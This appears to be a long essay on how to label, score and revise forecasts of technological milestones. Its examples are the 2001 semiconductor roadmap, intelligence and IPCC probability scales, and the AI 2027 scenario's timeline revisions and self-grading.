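By 2001 the American chip roadmap had become an international one, and 839 experts from five regions worked on it. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) sets out dated requirements in tables and uses three colours for the cells:

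- White means that manufacturers know how to meet the requirement and are already optimising the method.
- Yellow means that they know how to meet it.
- Red means that nobody knows a manufacturing method that inspires reasonable confidence.

Here are some of the targets, in nanometres, without their colours. The half pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines on a memory chip. The gate is the part of a transistor that switches it on and off.

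| Year of production | 2001 | 2003 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chip, half pitch | 130 | 100 | 90 | 65 | 45 | 22 |
| Processor, gate length | 65 | 45 | 37 | 25 | 18 | 9 |

ITRS expected that the 2016 length of about 9 nanometres would challenge even the most optimistic projections for the usual kind of transistor. In plain black type, that number looks as dependable as the 65 nanometres for 2001.

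The industry called the red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 roadmap warned that chipmakers could hit the wall by 2005, when they tried to make 100-nanometre chips. By 2001 they expected to make those chips in 2003, so the wall was two years away, down from six in 1999. Most of the red cells were within five years. Faster progress had brought the targets forward, but the missing solutions had not arrived any sooner.

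A red cell did not mean that the date was improbable. Red covered both values that the industry expected to reach eventually, perhaps late, and values it expected never to reach, because progress would stop or a workaround would make them irrelevant. The 2001 table put 90-nanometre memory chips in 2004, a year after the wall, and ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003) still projected them for 2004. A value in a white cell could also miss its date, for instance if a recession left companies without the money for a new factory.

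The colours did not show where a date came from either. The committee that set the overall targets wanted them to act as a "top-down business incentive", because the working groups tended to be cautious. A number could therefore be partly an estimate and partly an incentive. ITRS also says that some readers made the serious mistake of treating every number as "on the road to sure implementation", regardless of its colour.

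An AI roadmap could use the same color code. Month-long software tasks might be yellow, because developers can keep extending methods that have worked so far, and superintelligence would be red. The colors would show researchers where they need a breakthrough, but readers would also need to know how likely each date is.

### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence analysts use Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose 2015 version lists seven verbal expressions of likelihood with a numerical range for each. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave its authors a different scale in a 2010 guidance note.

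| ICD 203 | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

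Intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", while IPCC reports use "about as likely as not". If a roadmap labels a milestone "likely" without defining the term, readers can't tell which scale applies.

Both systems distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something happens, and confidence depends on how good the evidence is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers may also give each a 50% chance, but with low confidence, because one good tip could move the estimate to 80%. ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers.

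The IPCC bases its confidence ratings on the evidence and on how far experts agree. Agreement is less informative in AI forecasting because many of the experts have read the same few forecasts.

Readers often misunderstand verbal probabilities. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

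Publishing a scale that defines probability phrases does not ensure that readers will interpret them as intended. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people in 24 countries took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase improved their understanding.

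*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle et al., 2019) reports a similar experiment with 924 participants, using ICD 203's phrases. People's interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time on average without the numerical ranges, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note was not substantially better than leaving them out.

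A roadmap writer should therefore put "20%" next to the milestone rather than rely on a key at the end. Readers also need to know where the number came from, because it can look better supported than it is.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Critics objected that 2027 was no author's median by the time *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI at that point is 2028 and Lifland's is 2031. (They mean AI that is better than top experts at practically every mental task.)

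The team kept the story in 2027 after Kokotajlo's median moved, and Lifland told AXRP that nearly everyone on the team considered 2027 close to the most likely year. He has also argued that using the most likely year is fine as long as the writers are open about it. The team was fairly open about it, as the launch post on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

A scenario needs a date, so the most likely year is a reasonable choice. Putting that year in the title was less reasonable, because there it looks like the main finding. Lifland told AXRP that the name helped make people focus on the date more than the team had expected. He thought this was partly good, since many readers began to take fast progress more seriously, but others fixed on exactly 2027 or were annoyed that it wasn't the team's median.

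The confusion grew when the team released its new model. Lifland and colleagues list errors in articles by *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's result when every input is set to its median. Those are different statistics, so comparing them does not show how much anyone's view changed.

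This table compares like with like. The later most likely year comes from Lifland's AXRP interview.

| Forecast for AGI | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | Around 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 |

Each forecast moved one to four years later. Someone comparing the 2027 in the title with Lifland's new median would conclude that the forecast had slipped by about eight years.

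Some articles also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The model's website showed results for Lifland's inputs by default, and journalists missed the note about this next to the graphs. The team now shows Kokotajlo's inputs first, because readers expect his. It has also added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

"Scenario" is also useful as a reminder not to treat every detail as a prediction. Lifland explained on AXRP why a scenario shouldn't just list the most likely event at each point. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. It won't appear in the most likely version of any one month, but it has a 60% chance of happening at least once over 30 months. A story made up of the most likely months would be too uneventful, so writers have to include some improbable details, such as the exact goals that the AI develops in *AI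 2027*, which Lifland recalled the team considering perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

### Did the graphs need an "illustrative" notice?

After titotal's critique, one commenter argued that the forecast's graphs should have had a footnote calling them illustrative. The commenter had never put much weight on the technical analysis and suspected that the authors had chosen its details to fit their intuitions. The commenter thought that anyone who had taken the graphs for straightforward extrapolations would have reason to be disappointed.

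Lifland thought "illustrative purposes only" would be too strong a label. He had apologised for the hand-drawn curve, but the other graphs came from a model he thought deserved substantial weight. He agreed that the write-up had not prominently explained how many inputs were judgement calls. He hesitated to add a notice about this because some readers might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he admitted this could be motivated reasoning. He pointed out that the write-up began with a graph of three different forecasts, which showed how much the inputs mattered.

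The commenter replied that leaving out such a notice makes a forecast easier to attack. That seems right, and the harm is greater when a critic supplies the missing information. But Lifland was also right about the word "illustrative", which would have lumped METR's measurements together with the guessed 10%. A more specific notice would have addressed both points: "The 15-minute starting horizon is measured, but the 10% is our guess, and without it the date can move by years."

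Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped to write *AI 2027*, later labelled his own forecast well. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He wrote this after someone misinterpreted his views, and these probabilities would be hard to mistake for a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2027.

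A probability doesn't help much if people disagree about what would count as reaching the milestone. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader trying to arrange a bet about AI replacing knowledge workers asked whether to count individual jobs or types of job, and what "replace" means.

### A timeline with adjustable years

Vintage Data's *A Realistic AI Timeline* (2025) treats its dates very differently. Its writer, who trains language models, describes three stages. In 2026, small, specialised models become accurate enough for industry to rely on, and generative AI revenue grows tenfold or a hundredfold. By 2028, the leading companies train their agents inside simulations of their own systems. In 2030, a small laboratory announces an AGI that does badly on every benchmark.

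The writer explains that the timeline is fast "simply out of formal convenience", because decades of delay would be dull to read. Readers can multiply the years by two or even ten. The AGI entry is about five years after the post, so these multipliers would move it to 2035 or 2075.

By that account, the years are placeholders, and Vintage Data shows how they shaped the story. To make 2026 plausible, the writer adds a rapid spread of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers), breakthroughs in understanding how models reach their answers, and perhaps an economic crisis. An evidence-based forecaster would first estimate how soon these developments might happen and then work out the date.

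The order of the stages is a more serious claim. The writer argues that many industries tolerate error rates of at most 2%, so companies will adopt AI when it is accurate enough, even if it could do impressive things much earlier. Someone could dispute that argument whether or not 2026 is the right year. A label should therefore apply only to an entry's date, because a well-argued step can have an arbitrary year.

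"Illustrative" would fairly describe these years, but not the one in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, so he would have contradicted himself by telling readers to multiply the wait by ten.

Vintage Data weakens its presentation by putting the warning in the introduction and the years in the headings. The word "realistic" in the title doesn't help, although the writer explains that it refers to the current state of research, not to what will happen. If the years can stretch by a factor of ten, headings such as "first stage" and "second stage" would have been clearer but less vivid, which is presumably why the writer chose years.

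### A label for each date

A usable label needs six pieces of information. Here they are for the four-line roadmap, whose probabilities are invented.

| | 2027: month-long software tasks at 50% success | 2028: laboratory without human engineers | 2029: most remote office work | 2030: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of claim** | Prediction | Prediction | Placeholder | Scenario |
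| **Probability by the end of the year** | 70% | 20% | Not estimated | 40% if the 2027 and 2028 lines are on time |
| **Source of the date** | METR's trend, with a measured starting point and a fitted doubling time | A model's date for an easier milestone, the automated coder | Chosen because the list needed an entry for 2029 | Chosen: 15 years of research at 8.5 times the speed |
| **Weakest assumption** | Horizons keep doubling about as fast as they have since 2023 | A laboratory can do without people to notice the AI's failures | Employers hand over the work almost immediately | Research really becomes 8.5 times as fast |
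| **What would change it** | A best horizon below 60 hours in mid-2027 would move it to 2028 or later | Agents still failing most day-long research tasks at the end of 2027 would move it later | A panel's forecast for this exact milestone would replace it | A measured speed-up at a laboratory with automated coding would replace the 8.5 |
| **Last reviewed** | November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |

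The type of claim comes first because it determines how to read everything below it. If the 2028 line were a company's target, for instance, the source of the date would be the company's plan, and the weakest assumption might be that the company can raise enough money.

A milestone's probability should be the total chance of reaching it by its date. The earlier audit gave the 2028 milestone a 25% chance if the 2027 milestone is reached on time, which itself has a 70% chance. Multiplying the two gives 17.5%, and a small allowance for reaching the 2028 milestone some other way brings the total to about 20%. The 40% for the 2030 milestone is conditional because that milestone is part of a scenario. Its total chance by the same route is 7%, so quoting the 40% without its condition makes a much stronger claim.

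The 2029 line has no probability because an invented one would have no more support than the year does and would make the line look like a prediction. If the writer does have a view about how likely the milestone is, the line should become a prediction, with that view as its source.

"Weakest assumption" replaces a confidence level because it gives critics a specific claim to dispute, as the 10% figure did for titotal. A label of "low confidence" would warn readers without identifying such a claim.

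The entry for what would change the date has to describe something people could observe. For the 2027 line, that is the horizon in the middle of the year. At 131 days per doubling, a horizon grows about 2.6 times in half a year, so it would have to be about 63 hours by mid-2027 to reach 167 hours by the end of the year. If it were below 60 hours, the writer would have to give a reason to expect faster growth or move the date. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result.

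The review date matters because forecasts can change quickly. The AI Futures Project (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because METR had changed its tasks and tested new models. The project plans to update its forecasts every quarter. A roadmap that still used the older date would differ from its source's updated forecast by more than a year, and without a review date readers could not tell that it was outdated.

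### Labels that get lost

One objection is that nobody will see the labels, because people will screenshot the chart or copy "2028: An AI laboratory operates without human engineers" onto a slide without the table. Good evidence supports this objection. Chip engineers overlooked colours in the same cells as the numbers, and journalists missed a note right next to a graph.

The best response is to put part of the label in the line itself:

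- By the end of 2027 (70% likely): AI systems complete month-long software tasks with 50% success.
- By the end of 2028 (20% likely): An AI laboratory operates without human engineers.
- 2029 is a placeholder, so please suggest a better year: AI does most remote office work.
- If research becomes 8.5 times as fast after 2028, and 15 years of it remain: Superintelligence arrives about two years later.

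Anyone who copies these lines copies the warning along with the year. The full table can go on the same page as the roadmap, for readers who want to check a date. In a chart, a bar from 2027 to 2035 is harder to misquote than a dot on 2028. Any words readers need should be inside the image, since people often crop out captions.

Labelling speculative milestones makes a roadmap less elegant and probably less popular. A title like *AI 2027* is easier to remember and more likely to be shared than "AI, 20% by 2028", so writers who want attention have a reason to resist such labels. They can still use a striking title without a year, or give the most likely year and its probability together in the first sentence.

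People can also remove a label on purpose, or lose it when they retype the line from memory. A writer can't prevent that, but can consider before publishing what would happen if the year circulated without its label. For example, a reader who sees a milestone for office work dated 2029 might give up a training course because of a year that was only filling a gap in a list. If the writer wouldn't want anyone to act on the year alone, it would be safer to leave it out and ask readers for a date instead.

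## Grading and revising a roadmap

A label lets readers judge how much support a date had when the writer published it. As the dates arrive, readers can also compare the roadmap with what happened. Several scoring methods exist, and they can give the same roadmap very different grades.

### Four ways to score a date

The simplest way to grade a roadmap is to check whether each milestone happened by its date, but the grader needs a rule for milestones that arrive early. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* dated American chip restrictions to mid-2024, and they came sooner. That forecast was right if it meant "by mid-2024" but wrong if it meant "in mid-2024". Grading only by the deadline also rewards overly cautious forecasters, since someone who dates everything to 2100 will rarely miss.

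A grader can instead measure the error in years, and should record its direction, because errors that all go the same way suggest that the forecaster consistently predicts progress that is too fast or too slow. If five milestones were due by 2028 and only two have happened, the average error for those two may be small, so the grader should also record each of the other three as late by at least the time since its due date.

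The usual measure for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a milestone a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a mathematics gold medal by 2025 scored 0.95 on that question, where the worst possible score is 1. Most roadmaps, though, have too few milestones for a meaningful average.

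The fourth measure is the pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. If a roadmap predicts that a rise will take 12 months and it takes 16, the multiplier is 0.75. The multiplier suits scenarios because a scenario can predict the right events in the right order but get the pace wrong.

### Grading *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had no probabilities and few numbers, so only the first two methods work for most of it. Here are some of its main items.

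| Prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in 2022 that are fun to talk to but erratic | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | Right |
| Training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 | GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to Altman | Roughly right |
| American chip restrictions in mid-2024 | Late 2022 | Right event, date about a year and a half too late |
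| AI beats people at Diplomacy in 2025 | Late 2022 | Right event, date two to three years too late |
| Developers improve answers by letting models run for longer | OpenAI released o1, which works this way, in September 2024 | Right |
| AI-generated propaganda becomes a major force | It didn't | Wrong |
| The age of the AI assistant begins in 2026 | AI agents are in wide use, especially for programming | Probably right, but with no clear test |

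This is an impressive record for a forecast written more than a year before ChatGPT. In both of the dated predictions that Kokotajlo got wrong, the world moved faster than he expected.

He made the forecast with very little formal modelling. He wrote down what he expected in one year, then asked what would follow in the next. But the forecast's success is weaker evidence for this method than it looks, because people noticed it after it had done well. Suppose a lucky guesser has a 3% chance of doing this well. For one forecaster chosen in advance, luck would be a poor explanation. But if 50 people had published similar forecasts, the chance that at least one got this lucky would be 78%.

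Nobody knows how many comparable forecasts were made in 2021. Probably few were this detailed, and getting several specific things right is harder than getting one right, so Kokotajlo deserves some credit for judgement. His record is a reason to read his next forecast carefully, but it isn't evidence for any particular date in it. He could be good at predicting what will happen and still be wrong by a year or two about when, as he was with Diplomacy.

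### *AI 2027* after its first year

*AI 2027* has far more numbers, which makes it easier to grade. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It concluded that quantitative measures were progressing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Result |
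|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly on pace |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| How much AI speeds up software research | Rising through 2025 | Well behind |

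The biggest surprise was in programming. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise by 13 points, to 85%, but they rose by only 2.5, to 74.5%. Faulty tests may explain some of the shortfall. At least 82 of the benchmark's problems have them, and a system that failed only those problems would score at most 83.6%, less than the scenario predicted. But 74.5% is well below 83.6%, so a large part of the shortfall was real.

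OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion in April 2025 and took about six months to reach $500 billion. In the scenario, this took two or three months, so on this measure the actual pace was between a third and a half of the predicted pace.

The research speed-up scored worst, at 17%. An *AI 2027* author explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was so low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team first estimated that AI was making research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted a rise to 1.5 times. It now thinks the true figures were 1.1 at the start and 1.3 at the end. The team would have predicted the rise of 0.2 correctly and misjudged only where AI stood in 2025, but measured from the original 1.3, there would be no progress.

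The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the *AI 2027* website, which the authors call erroneous, and at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The second comparison is better for working out what the model implies about the future. But a forecast should be graded on what its authors published, and readers in 2025 saw the website's curve.

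The qualitative predictions are harder to grade, because a verdict like "this seems correct" depends on judgement. The scenario predicted AI agents that could order a burrito but would struggle to find many users, which was about right. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team now estimates the lead at zero to two months. It also predicted no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then in July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, started calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted, but Grok's was only partly prompted, so the authors could not decide whether it counted.

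### How the weighting changes the grade

The 65% is an average across categories, such as revenue and computing power. Different ways of averaging the categories gave between 58% and 66%. If every prediction counts equally instead, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

The difference comes from computing power, which is the subject of seven of the 15 individual predictions. Most of those seven were on pace, so they raise the average. The AI Futures Project argues that they should count for less, because its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and other measures track capability directly.

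That is a sensible argument, and the forecasters chose the average that made their own scenario look less accurate. But they made the argument after the results were known. Another team could pick whichever average made its forecast look better and find a good argument for it too. It is safer to publish the weights along with the forecast.

### From 65% to a new date

In *AI 2027*, "takeoff" lasts from January to December 2027. It begins when AI can do all of a company's coding and ends with superintelligence. To convert a pace into new dates, divide the predicted waiting time by the pace:

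new date = start + (predicted date − start) ÷ pace

The scenario starts in April 2025. January 2027 is 21 months later, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, which gives December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after the start, and 33 ÷ 0.65 is about 51 months, which gives June 2029. This matches the AI Futures Project's own result of late 2027 to mid-2029. The other averages give these dates:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
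|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

So the choice of average moves the start of takeoff by almost a year.

The calculation assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order, and that one multiplier applies to all of them. It also assumes that a pace measured over nine months of 2025 will hold until 2029. A constant pace is an odd assumption for the second half of the scenario, which is about AI speeding up its own development. The forecasters expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, and when they allowed for this with their newer model, takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

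By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they write that a pace of 75% would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo adds that 60% would make it early 2028.

AI progress may have sped up between February and August, but the forecasters also changed what they graded. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad SWE-bench one, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They also began grading the research speed-up from public models separately from the speed-up from companies' internal models. Each change is easy to defend, but together they make it impossible to compare 65% with 75% directly. Grading the old list again alongside the new one would have solved this.

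### What was due by the end of 2026

The February grading also lists the scenario's predictions for the end of 2026. With about six weeks left, most of the outcomes are fairly clear.

| Due by the end of 2026 | Latest evidence | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| $55 billion in annualized revenue at the leading company | Over $65 billion at Anthropic in July, near $70 billion at OpenAI in September | Met early, if the reports are right |
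| A valuation of $2.5 trillion | OpenAI seeking money at about $1.4 trillion in September | Missed |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | Possibly 2.4 times at Anthropic, but very uncertain | Probably met |
| An 80% time horizon of three working weeks (120 hours) | 3.1 hours in May | Missed |

The revenue figures come from unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so either company could pass the $55 billion mark without taking in that much during the year.

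OpenAI's valuation comes from Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The scenario's valuation forecast will very probably count as a miss, but OpenAI is only about four months behind it. Assuming smooth growth from $500 billion in June 2025 to $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026, the scenario's leading company would have been worth $1.4 trillion around June 2026. OpenAI was seeking that valuation in late September. It was also roughly four months late in reaching $500 billion, so it has kept pace with the scenario since then.

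The research speed-up, which scored 17% in the first grading, may now be ahead of schedule. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. The scenario's figure of 1.9 covers only software research. If half of progress comes from better methods, as the April 2025 model assumed, and AI speeds up only that half, then work on methods must be going 2.4 times as fast to give a total of 1.7.

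But the low end of METR's interval for the overall pace is 1.3, and the same calculation then gives about 1.5 for work on methods, which would be a miss. Few people can check which figure is closer to the truth, because of Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up its research but says "it’s hard to say exactly how much".

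The time horizon is a clear miss. At one doubling every four months, 3.1 hours in May becomes about 12 hours by the end of December, a tenth of the scenario's figure. Even Naam's figure of 26.7 hours for September, which he thinks is far too high, would have to double more than twice in four months to get there. He also finds that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied.

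Horizons were on pace in February but far behind in December because the scenario's curve accelerates. Most of its growth comes late, and in its first year it was hard to distinguish from steady doubling.

It is strange for research to speed up on schedule when the ability that was supposed to drive the speedup is so far behind. Either AI can speed up research a great deal without managing three-week projects alone, or METR's estimate from Anthropic is too high. The scenario assumed that this ability and the speed of research would rise together, so in either case it is wrong about something, and a single pace multiplier would hide the error.

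The August update also grades the story's middle chapters. It rates the early-2026 section, "Coding Automation", as very accurate. The scenario predicted that in mid-2026 China would merge its AI projects and make computing power a national priority, which the update counts as a miss. The update also expresses doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the level of security that the scenario gave its leading company.

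### Four updates in a year

The forecasters have revised their dates as well as grading them. This table shows their median dates for an automated coder.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New METR results, and a lower estimate of the time horizon required |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Two new methods that gave similar dates |
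| November 2026 | 2027 or earlier (implied) | 2027 or earlier (implied) | METR's report on Anthropic |

The November dates are implied because that update is mainly about the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone that should come after the automated coder and that all the authors now expect in 2027. This milestone arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI.

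One of August's new methods starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that they were working twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. A reader objected that helping programmers is different from replacing them, since a tool that makes them 20 times as fast may still produce nothing without them. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so the speed-up is a fair guide to how much is left.

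Kokotajlo was struck that three methods (this one, one based on revenue and the older one based on time horizons) gave "basically the same answer, independently", and this made him slightly more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, except for Lifland, who had seen the output of the simple version. They also say they may still have been subconsciously biased.

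Less than three months later, they had to start again. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast's Brier score is about 0.92.

They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. This is a risky way to repair a model. When an event had a very low probability under a model, the world may be in an unlikely state or the model may be wrong, and if the model is wrong, its few matching runs are no more trustworthy than the rest. The forecasters did check the result against simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also discuss why the model failed, without reaching a firm conclusion.

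### Honest revision and moving the goalposts

In 2025, the forecasters moved their median dates later. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as an admission of error, called the scenario a work of fiction, and concluded that AGI was not coming in 2027. A year later, the same forecasters published an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". 2027 hasn't happened yet, so it is too early to judge either claim.

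Marcus is right that a large revision counts against any confidence people had in the earlier date. But if critics treat every revision as an admission of failure, forecasters will learn not to revise. A better test of honesty is whether readers can reconstruct what changed, which requires dated versions, stated reasons and consistent definitions.

The AI Futures Project does well on the first two. Its updates are dated and explained, and its old forecasts stay online. After people misread its title, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) added a note to its introduction, marked as added on 22 November 2025. Small changes are harder to follow. The August post on the project's own site puts Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones, but a copy on a forum puts them about four months behind.

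The definitions have moved more. The original milestone was the superhuman coder, the December 2025 model switched to the easier automated coder, and the November 2026 update concentrates on the superhuman AI researcher. The authors announced each change and had reasons for it, so this isn't cheating, but anyone who compares a 2025 date with a 2026 one has to check that both refer to the same thing. (The lower time-horizon requirement in April is a different kind of change. It left the milestone alone and altered a guess about what reaching it would take.)

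A condition can also work as a loophole. Since August, the dates have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This was an improvement, because the forecasters had not previously settled whether they were allowing for slowdowns, and some had assumed the opposite of what their documentation implied. But the November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" and leaves "substantial" undefined. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, that pause could be used to excuse the forecast. The forecasters should specify now how long a pause would have to be, and at how many companies, to count as substantial.

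Revisions that keep moving in the same direction can reveal a problem, even if they are fully documented. A forecaster who can tell that the next revision will move the date earlier should make that revision immediately. All the 2026 revisions moved the date earlier, after those of 2025 had moved it later. These revisions are too few to prove much, but they fit a complaint in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people are only now reacting to things the companies had been saying for months. In the same post, thezvi agrees with the direction of the November update, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

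### Who does the grading

Most of the grades so far come from the forecasters themselves or their friends. Self-grading has one advantage, since forecasters know what they meant, but they also have an incentive to remember their meaning as closer to what happened than it was.

*AI 2027*'s worst prediction was that a survey would show rising public concern about AI. The level of concern it measured barely changed. In the August post, the authors wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader commented on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasters mostly meet people who are interested in AI, and that the survey was more trustworthy than their impressions. One author agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the measure the team had chosen in advance.

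The same discussion produced a better reason to leave the item out of the pace calculation, which is that public awareness doesn't change how fast AI improves. The reader accepted this and suggested grading public concern separately. That seems right, because the miss stays on the record but no longer affects the predicted date of an automated coder. The reason would have been more convincing, though, if someone had thought of it before the prediction failed, because leaving out the worst score also raises the average.

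An outside grader would help, and doesn't need to be an expert if the resolution criteria are good. The AI Futures Project publishes its predictions and grades in a spreadsheet, so anyone can recalculate the averages with different weights.

### Deciding in advance what would change the date

Sarma and colleagues want governments to set their triggers in advance. Besides the 50% threshold for automated AI research, they suggest a trigger for when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. If either were met, plans that assume AGI is far off would need another look. They also want each policy to follow the evidence closest to it, with safety rules based on what AI can do and help for workers based on what is happening to jobs. They add that a yearly review will be too slow if the important changes come in the late 2020s.

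AI is still far from managing such projects, by METR's measurements. It is closer to the 50% threshold. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic rated Claude as "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But Sarma and colleagues may not count leading work under human supervision as substantially automating it.

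The same approach works for a roadmap. In February the AI Futures Project listed what it would watch during 2026, including company revenues, time horizons and studies of how much AI speeds up research. But it didn't say how far any result would move its dates. Within five days of METR's November report, the forecasters moved their dates by a year or more, and readers couldn't tell whether this was the right amount.

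A trigger needs an observation, a source and a response. For the invented 2028 line about a laboratory without human engineers, a trigger could read, "If an outside assessor finds that AI has made a company's overall progress at least 1.5 times as fast, we will review this date within a month and expect to move it at least six months earlier." The line's label already has a trigger for moving the date later (agents still failing most day-long research tasks at the end of 2027), but the writer should add how much later, such as at least a year. The writer may have good reasons to respond differently, but will have to explain them.
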